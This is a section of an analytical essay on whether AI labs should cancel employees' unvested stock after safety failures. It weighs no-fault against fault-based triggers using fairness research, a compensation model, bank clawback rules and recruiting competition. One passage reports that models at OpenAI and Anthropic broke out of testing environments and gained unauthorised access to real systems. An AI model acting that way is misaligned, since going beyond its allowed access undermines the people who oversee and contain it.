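People mind a loss less if they think the decision was properly made. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley (1990) set 179 students a target for a task. Some could comment before the experimenter fixed the target, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. Students who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who commented afterwards still thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

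Explanations help as well. Jerald Greenberg (1990) studied a manufacturer that cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. Managers at one plant fully explained the reasons and said how much they regretted the cut, while managers at the other said very little. Employee theft rose at both plants, but less where managers had explained the cut. The workers had done nothing to cause the cut, which makes it fairly close to a no-fault forfeiture, but they lost about a week and a half's wages, while an AI lab researcher could lose most of her wealth.

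In a later study, Lind, Greenberg and two colleagues interviewed nearly 1,000 people who had recently lost their jobs. About 1% of those who felt their employer had handled the dismissal very fairly had sued over it, compared with 17% of those who felt their employer had handled it very unfairly. People who sue may remember the process as worse than it was, so fair treatment probably explains only part of that gap.

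A fault-based trigger gives a hearing an obvious purpose, because the researcher can explain why she stopped testing when she did, produce her records and challenge the experts. An automatic no-fault trigger leaves her with little to say, because nothing about her conduct could change the result. The lab could still let staff dispute whether the event met the definition, and explain how it had decided. It might also hear from people who would face real hardship from the loss, though each exception would make the rule less automatic.

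No-fault triggers are more consistent, which researchers also say makes a procedure seem fair. Everyone covered loses the same percentage, and nobody can escape by being popular with the board. But the same percentage of unvested stock can be a much larger share of one person's total holdings than of another's. A 20% cut would take $600,000 from the researcher, or 15% of her $4 million. A founder with $1 billion of vested shares and $10 million of unvested ones would lose $2 million, or about 0.2% of his holdings. Staff would quickly notice this gap, which the lab could reduce by putting some of the founder's vested shares at risk or by setting a higher percentage for executives.

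A good procedure can also make people accept a loss they shouldn't have had to bear. The students who spoke too late to change anything still felt better treated. A lab that held sympathetic hearings before taking away blameless employees' stock might get fewer complaints, but the hearings wouldn't make the loss any more deserved.

### Agreeing to the risk

Consent is supporters' best answer to the charge that no-fault forfeiture takes pay from careful people who don't deserve to lose it. Some philosophers who want society to compensate people for bad luck make an exception for those who gambled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they would treat someone who lost her savings in a high-stakes bet differently from someone who lost them in an earthquake. A researcher who chose a larger stock award with a no-fault trigger over a smaller one without it is much like the gambler.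 If the lab added the trigger to stock she already held, she would be closer to the earthquake victim.

Most real cases would fall between these, because the employee may not have been offered another version or may not have known how likely the trigger was to apply. A lab could strengthen her consent by offering both kinds of award and publishing its estimate of the risk. If hardly anyone chose the no-fault award, the lab would learn something about how fair its staff thought the price was.

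What people feel they have already been promised also matters. In a telephone survey of Canadians, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1986) described a small company whose business was doing badly. When the company cut wages by 10%, 61% of people called this unfair. When it instead dropped a customary bonus worth 10% of pay, only 20% did. In both cases the workers lost the same amount and were blameless. A lab would therefore probably cause less anger by cancelling a separate safety award than by cancelling stock that employees regard as their ordinary pay.

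Lynn Hannan, Vicky Hoffman and Donald Moser (2005) compared two contracts that paid the same but were worded differently, one as a bonus for good results and the other as a penalty for bad ones. Participants thought the bonus was fairer but worked harder under the penalty. A lab that presented its trigger as a reward for safe releases might therefore find that staff resented it less but also responded to it less.

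### OpenAI's exit terms

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI lab staff about forfeiture, but a 2024 dispute at OpenAI shows how some reacted to a threat to their stock. That May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity. Some had seven days to decide. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April without signing, said the equity he expected to lose was about 85% of his family's wealth.

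Within days, Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote publicly that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over a refusal to sign. He said that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, and it released most of them from the promise of silence.

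OpenAI's terms were meant to keep people silent, whereas a safety trigger would serve a very different purpose. The terms also failed every test of fairness. Kokotajlo had done nothing to deserve the threatened loss, the short deadline made it hard to get advice, the stock had already vested, and many employees hadn't understood when they accepted it that OpenAI could use it this way. The anger therefore doesn't show that staff would reject a clearly written trigger on new, unvested awards. But OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, which suggests that a lab can lose its employees' trust just by threatening forfeiture.

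In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI staff and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to promise not to interfere with people's vested pay as punishment for raising concerns about risk. A committee with wide discretion to cancel stock after a "safety failure" could punish a critic this way, for example by deciding that her public warning had broken the lab's safety rules. Lab staff who remember 2024 would have good reason to ask that the award's written terms forbid this, and that someone outside the company decide whether a failure has happened.

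## What each trigger costs in recruiting and retention

A rival lab without a trigger may hire an employee who thinks her own lab's trigger is unfair, so a lab that adopts one has to pay more to attract the same people. The size of the increase depends mainly on how often careful employees lose stock under the trigger.

### The extra pay a careful researcher would want

Suppose the researcher does all the testing she reasonably can, and there is still a 1% chance each year of a serious incident involving her work. If one happened, a no-fault trigger would take her $3 million of unvested stock and leave her with $1 million. That risk costs her an average of $30,000 a year.

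She would want more than $30,000 to accept the risk if, as before, every halving of her wealth hurts equally. Economists call this logarithmic utility, because it values wealth of w at ln(w). Falling from $4 million to $1 million is two halvings. If p is the chance of the loss, an award with the trigger is as good for her as having this much wealth for certain, in millions of dollars:

c = 4^(1 − p)

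When p is 1%, c is about 3.945, so the lab has to pay her about $55,000 a year more than a rival without the trigger to be just as attractive.

Under a fault-based trigger, she loses the stock only if investigators wrongly blame her. If they wrongly blame one careful person in ten, as in the earlier examples, her risk is 0.1% a year. That risk costs her $3,000 on average, and she would want about $5,500 to accept it.

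What matters here is how likely she thinks an incident is, which may be very different from the lab's own estimate.

| Chance of an incident, in her view | Average loss, no-fault | Extra pay wanted, no-fault | Extra pay wanted, fault-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $30,000 | $55,000 | $5,500 |
| 2% | $60,000 | $109,000 | $11,000 |
| 5% | $150,000 | $268,000 | $28,000 |
| 10% | $300,000 | $518,000 | $55,000 |

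Some people are more cautious than logarithmic utility implies. If the value of an extra dollar fell with the square of her wealth, she would want about $117,000 to accept the 1% risk and $12,000 to accept the 0.1% risk. A finding of negligence could also reduce her future earnings. If she lost another $500,000 that way, the fault-based figure under logarithmic utility would rise from $5,500 to about $8,300, still far below the no-fault figure.

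If an incident would cut the share price by 40% even without the trigger, the trigger adds only about $41,000 of the $55,000 cost. She would face the other $14,000 at any lab whose stock carried the same risk. The lab also saves $30,000 a year on average by cancelling stock, unless it gives the stock to victims.

These sums are small for a large lab. If 5,000 employees each wanted $55,000 a year, the lab would pay $275 million a year, while Anthropic's staff held stock worth well over $200 billion at its listing. But most of the $275 million would be wasted on people like the billing engineer. Covering only the 50 people with the most influence over a release would cost $2.75 million a year.

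Employees want much less compensation per dollar at risk when the forfeiture is smaller. If a no-fault trigger took only 10% of her unvested stock, she would want about $3,100 to accept a 1% risk, barely more than the average loss of $3,000. She would want more than that under a fault-based trigger that could take everything.

### Whether clawbacks have raised executives' pay

An employer shouldn't have to pay people extra for a risk they can easily avoid. Erkens and colleagues apply this to chief executives. A chief executive who could lose pay for misreporting can avoid the loss by reporting honestly, but if a subordinate's error could also trigger the loss, the company has to offer more. In theory, then, a strict no-fault clawback should raise pay unless the company also reduces the risk of errors.

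The evidence is mixed on whether clawbacks raise executive pay. *The Costs and Benefits of Clawback Provisions in CEO Compensation* (Chen, Greene and Owers, 2015) found that companies with clawbacks paid their chief executives more and tied pay more closely to performance. *Valuation Consequences of Clawback Provisions* reports no evidence that pay rose after adoption, and Erkens and colleagues found that pay fell under strong clawback policies.

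These studies looked at companies that had chosen to adopt clawbacks, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In Erkens and colleagues' data, 15% of the companies about to adopt a strong clawback were making a loss, compared with 32% of those with no clawback, and their sales were growing about half as fast. Erkens and colleagues also cite *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin, 2013) for the finding that larger companies are more likely to adopt. Large companies generally pay chief executives more, so in a simple comparison, a pay difference that existed before the clawback could look like its effect.

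The bias can also run the other way. A company whose executives would demand a lot of money to accept a clawback can decide not to have one, so the companies that do adopt clawbacks are mostly those where it was cheap. *Clawback Provisions, Executive Pay, and Accounting Manipulation* (Remesal, 2018) reports that Chen and colleagues' model predicts companies are less likely to adopt clawbacks when managers are more averse to risk and earnings are more volatile. An AI lab with fast-changing fortunes and a researcher who could lose most of her wealth fits that description, so data from voluntary adopters probably understate the extra pay she would want.

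Remesal tried to correct for this kind of bias by using connections between company boards. A board is more likely to adopt a clawback if its directors know people at companies that have one. He measured adoption at companies that were two steps away in this network and in a different industry, because their choices should have little to do with how the company wants to pay its executives. Ordinary comparisons showed very little effect on the structure of pay. With the correction, unvested pay became 34% more sensitive to company performance at companies with few independent directors and 26% less sensitive at those with many. These results concern the timing of pay rather than its level, but they show that a simple comparison can miss large effects.

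Rule 10D-1 gives better evidence because listed companies could not choose whether to comply. Dambra, Pawliczek and Schonberger found that chief executives' pay did not rise. Richter (2025) reports in *Research suggests SEC rule to curb CEO pay improves financial reporting* that some companies tied more of that pay to performance measures that the clawback covers. Schonberger had expected boards to rearrange pay to protect their executives, according to Leeds School of Business.

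This is more reassuring for a lab that wants a no-fault rule for its executives than for one considering a trigger for researchers. Rule 10D-1 requires companies to take back only what an executive was overpaid, which is usually a small part of his wealth. It also applied to every listed company at once, so an executive could not avoid it by moving to another listed company, whereas a researcher could avoid a trigger that only one lab had adopted by changing labs.

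### Replacing stock that a new employee gives up

Employers often replace the deferred pay that new recruits lose by leaving their old jobs. British banks call this a buy-out. Suppose a banker forfeits £1 million of deferred bonuses by moving to a rival, which promises her another £1 million. If loans she made at her old bank later go bad, that bank has nothing left to cancel. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Buy-outs of variable remuneration* (2016), a consultation paper, explains that buy-outs let people escape this kind of cancellation, known as malus, by changing jobs.

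The regulators had considered banning buy-outs, but banks warned that without an international agreement, a ban would put British firms at a disadvantage. Another option was to make banks let departing bankers keep their deferred bonuses. That would have weakened one of the main reasons banks defer pay, which is to discourage people from leaving.

The Prudential Regulation Authority decided to make the forfeiture terms follow the banker to her new job. Its final rules, described in a policy statement later that year, cover buy-outs agreed since January 1, 2017. The old bank gives her a statement of her unvested bonuses, and the buy-out can't exceed their total. Her new contract must allow the new bank to reduce the buy-out. If the old bank later decides that it would have cut her bonus had she stayed, it tells the new bank, which must make the same cut or try to recover the money.

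The old bank could abuse this power, so it must give her its reasons, consider her reply and decide fairly. The PRA rulebook lets her sue for losses if the bank doesn't. As with ordinary clawback, the bank can't cut her pay simply because its business did badly. The PRA thought a former employer could too easily misuse that ground. The same concern applies to a lab with a loosely defined no-fault trigger, since a former employer has little reason to be generous.

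Buy-outs would be an even bigger problem for an AI lab, because an employee can often foresee harm. Suppose the researcher learns that a model already on the market has a dangerous flaw and puts the chance of serious harm in the next year at 20%. Under a no-fault trigger, she would give up about $970,000 to avoid the risk to her stock. If a rival offers to replace all $3 million, she can avoid that risk by leaving, without giving up any money. The lab would then lose the person who knows most about the flaw just when it needs her to fix it. A fault-based trigger would give a careful tester much less reason to leave, but a careless one would still have a strong reason.

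A rule like the PRA's would remove this escape. A no-fault trigger would be fairly easy to carry over if it depended on an event outsiders could verify, such as a number of deaths. With a fault-based trigger, the new lab would have to act on a competitor's finding that the employee was negligent, and the competitor might want to punish her for leaving, so a right to an independent hearing would be more important.

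Even the PRA's rule applies only between employers that the PRA regulates. If a banker leaves for a firm outside the rules, that firm can give her a replacement bonus that the old bank's decisions don't affect. A researcher could similarly get outside such a rule by moving to a start-up or a company abroad.

### Why Britain loosened its deferral rules

Since October 2025, British banks have had to defer senior managers' bonuses for at least four years, instead of up to seven. The regulators had proposed five. They expected shorter deferral to help British firms attract and retain talent by bringing the rules closer to those of other countries, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) policy statement on the change. Sam Woods, who heads the PRA, called the changes part of "our commitment to boosting UK competitiveness" in the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes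 to banker bonuses for 2025*.

About 30% of bad outcomes take more than four years to come to light, so the PRA accepted a real loss of protection and relied partly on clawback to make up for it. Its decision shows that competition for staff can weaken pay rules even when a regulator imposes them. It is weaker evidence that strict rules had driven many people away, because the banks arguing for looser rules also stood to save money.

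The regulators also thought that shorter deferral might lead banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary. This matters for a lab because staff who dislike a trigger could ask for cash instead of stock. If the researcher negotiated $1 million more in salary and $1 million less in stock, her total pay would be the same, but the lab could cancel only $2 million of it.

### Competition for AI researchers

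AI researchers can move between labs quickly. John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 and had left Anthropic by February 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI co-founder John Schulman has left Anthropic after less than a year*. His case doesn't show how often researchers move, but a senior researcher can change labs twice before many stock awards start to vest.

In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told Meta employees that this was misleading and that only a few people in senior roles had received such offers. Someone choosing between offers that differ by tens of millions of dollars will hardly notice a trigger that she values at $55,000, but it could easily matter to the researcher if two labs made her similar offers.

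Labs also compete by making their stock less conditional. In December 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would no longer make new employees wait six months before any of their stock vested. A safety trigger would add a condition while rivals are removing theirs. Faster vesting would also leave less unvested stock subject to malus, whichever trigger the lab chose.

### Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic

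At least one researcher has given up his stock because of his views about safety. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after four months. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said employees had to stay for six months before any stock vested, so he left with none. If he had stayed, his first stock would have vested around when Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq.

Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. He cited the lost stock as evidence of his sincerity, pointing out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

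His case shows that the prospect of losing stock doesn't keep everyone at a lab. It is much weaker evidence of whether a forfeiture trigger would drive people away, because he chose to give up the stock and no safety failure had put it at risk. He also still held stock in OpenAI, so he may have found the loss easier to bear than someone whose wealth was all in one company. His case isn't evidence of a trend either. Axios noted that other researchers had resigned over safety, but after years of work and presumably with vested stock.

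### Who would be put off

A no-fault trigger worries recent recruits most because they tend to have less other wealth. Suppose three employees each have $3 million of unvested stock and face a 1% risk of losing it. One has $200,000 of other wealth, one has $1 million and one has $100 million. To accept the risk, the first would want about $87,500 a year in extra pay, the second $55,000 and the third $30,400. A lab that offered everyone the same extra pay would overpay its richest employees and might still lose the newest ones.

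Safety staff are the next group a lab should worry about, because their work puts them close to incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added safeguards. If a no-fault trigger had covered any unauthorised access by a model, the testers could have been among the first to lose stock. After two such incidents in one summer, a tester might reasonably put her annual risk of losing stock under a broad trigger at 5% or 10% instead of 1%.

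Limiting the trigger to small teams makes it a better deterrent but would make this problem worse. After a failed test, testers would lose their stock while the researchers who train models would keep theirs. Compensating 20 testers for a 5% risk of forfeiture, at $268,000 each, would cost the lab about $5.4 million a year. The lab could easily afford that, but if it doesn't pay, testers have a good reason to ask for a transfer.

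People who expect AI to do serious harm, some of whom already work at the labs, could react to the risk of forfeiture in different ways. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Forfeiture would not matter in that case, but a person with such fears probably also expects more of the smaller disasters that would make her lose the stock.

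If a lab with a no-fault trigger pays everyone an extra $55,000, the deal is attractive to a researcher who thinks the risk of an incident is 0.1% and would have accepted about $5,500, but not to a colleague who thinks the risk is 10% and would want $518,000. Over time, this unwelcome selection could leave the lab with fewer worried people and more who are confident that nothing will go wrong. A fault-based trigger has a much weaker selection effect, because a careful researcher would want only $55,000 even at a 10% risk of an incident.

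On the other hand, a researcher who worries about disasters may prefer a lab whose executives forfeit deferred pay when one happens. She might accept less money there, just as some people accept lower pay at a charity. No one has measured how many lab staff feel this way. This preference seems more likely if the trigger applies to the people who approve releases than if it applies to her.

Either trigger could also attract careful people and discourage careless ones. Using the earlier figures, a careless researcher faces a 2% chance of an incident, and investigators would catch her 60% of the time. She would want about $109,000 to accept the no-fault trigger and $66,000 to accept the fault-based one, while a careful colleague would want $55,000 and $5,500. The difference between the two researchers is $54,000 under the no-fault trigger and $60,500 under the fault-based one, so the fault-based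 trigger discourages careless applicants slightly more, at a tenth of the cost for each careful one. This assumes that careless people know they are careless, which many probably don't.

### A common rule across labs

If every leading lab had the same trigger, the researcher could not escape it by joining a rival, so each lab could keep her with a smaller premium. She would still dislike the risk and could leave for a university, an investment firm or a start-up, but for many AI researchers these jobs pay less or offer less interesting work. Consistent with this, pay did not rise when Rule 10D-1 required all listed companies to adopt the same recovery rule.

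A common rule would also reduce the selection against worried staff, at least among the labs it covered, but it would do so by leaving employees with fewer alternatives. The lab saves money because the researcher can no longer use a better offer to bargain, so she bears more of the cost of the risk.

American antitrust law makes it hard for labs to agree among themselves on a forfeiture rule. Competing employers generally may not agree on what they pay their staff, and a forfeiture condition affects the value of a stock award. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach one another's employees. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a class action by staff.

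The labs could reply that they meant to prevent disasters, not to hold down pay. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A professional society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. A court might be more willing to accept a narrow safety term that left labs free to compete on the amount of pay, but no lab could be sure that it would.

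An agreement about buy-outs would be even riskier. If labs promised to cap the stock they offered one another's staff, or to cancel it at a former employer's request, they would limit what a researcher could gain by moving. The PRA saw a similar danger in its own rule, which large banks might use to stop people leaving for rivals. It responded by imposing a duty of fairness and letting the new bank ask for an exemption from a manifestly unfair cut. A private agreement between labs would have no regulator to impose such a duty or grant exemptions.

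Labs have safer ways to reach a common rule. One lab can adopt a trigger publicly, and others can copy it if each decides independently. An outside body could publish model terms, as long as labs don't use it to exchange their plans for pay. The surest way is legislation, as with Rule 10D-1, and American law generally protects companies that lobby for it together. Congress would still have to decide whether the rule covered foreign labs that hire in the United States or start-ups with ten employees. If it exempted start-ups, a researcher worried about forfeiting her stock could still leave for one.
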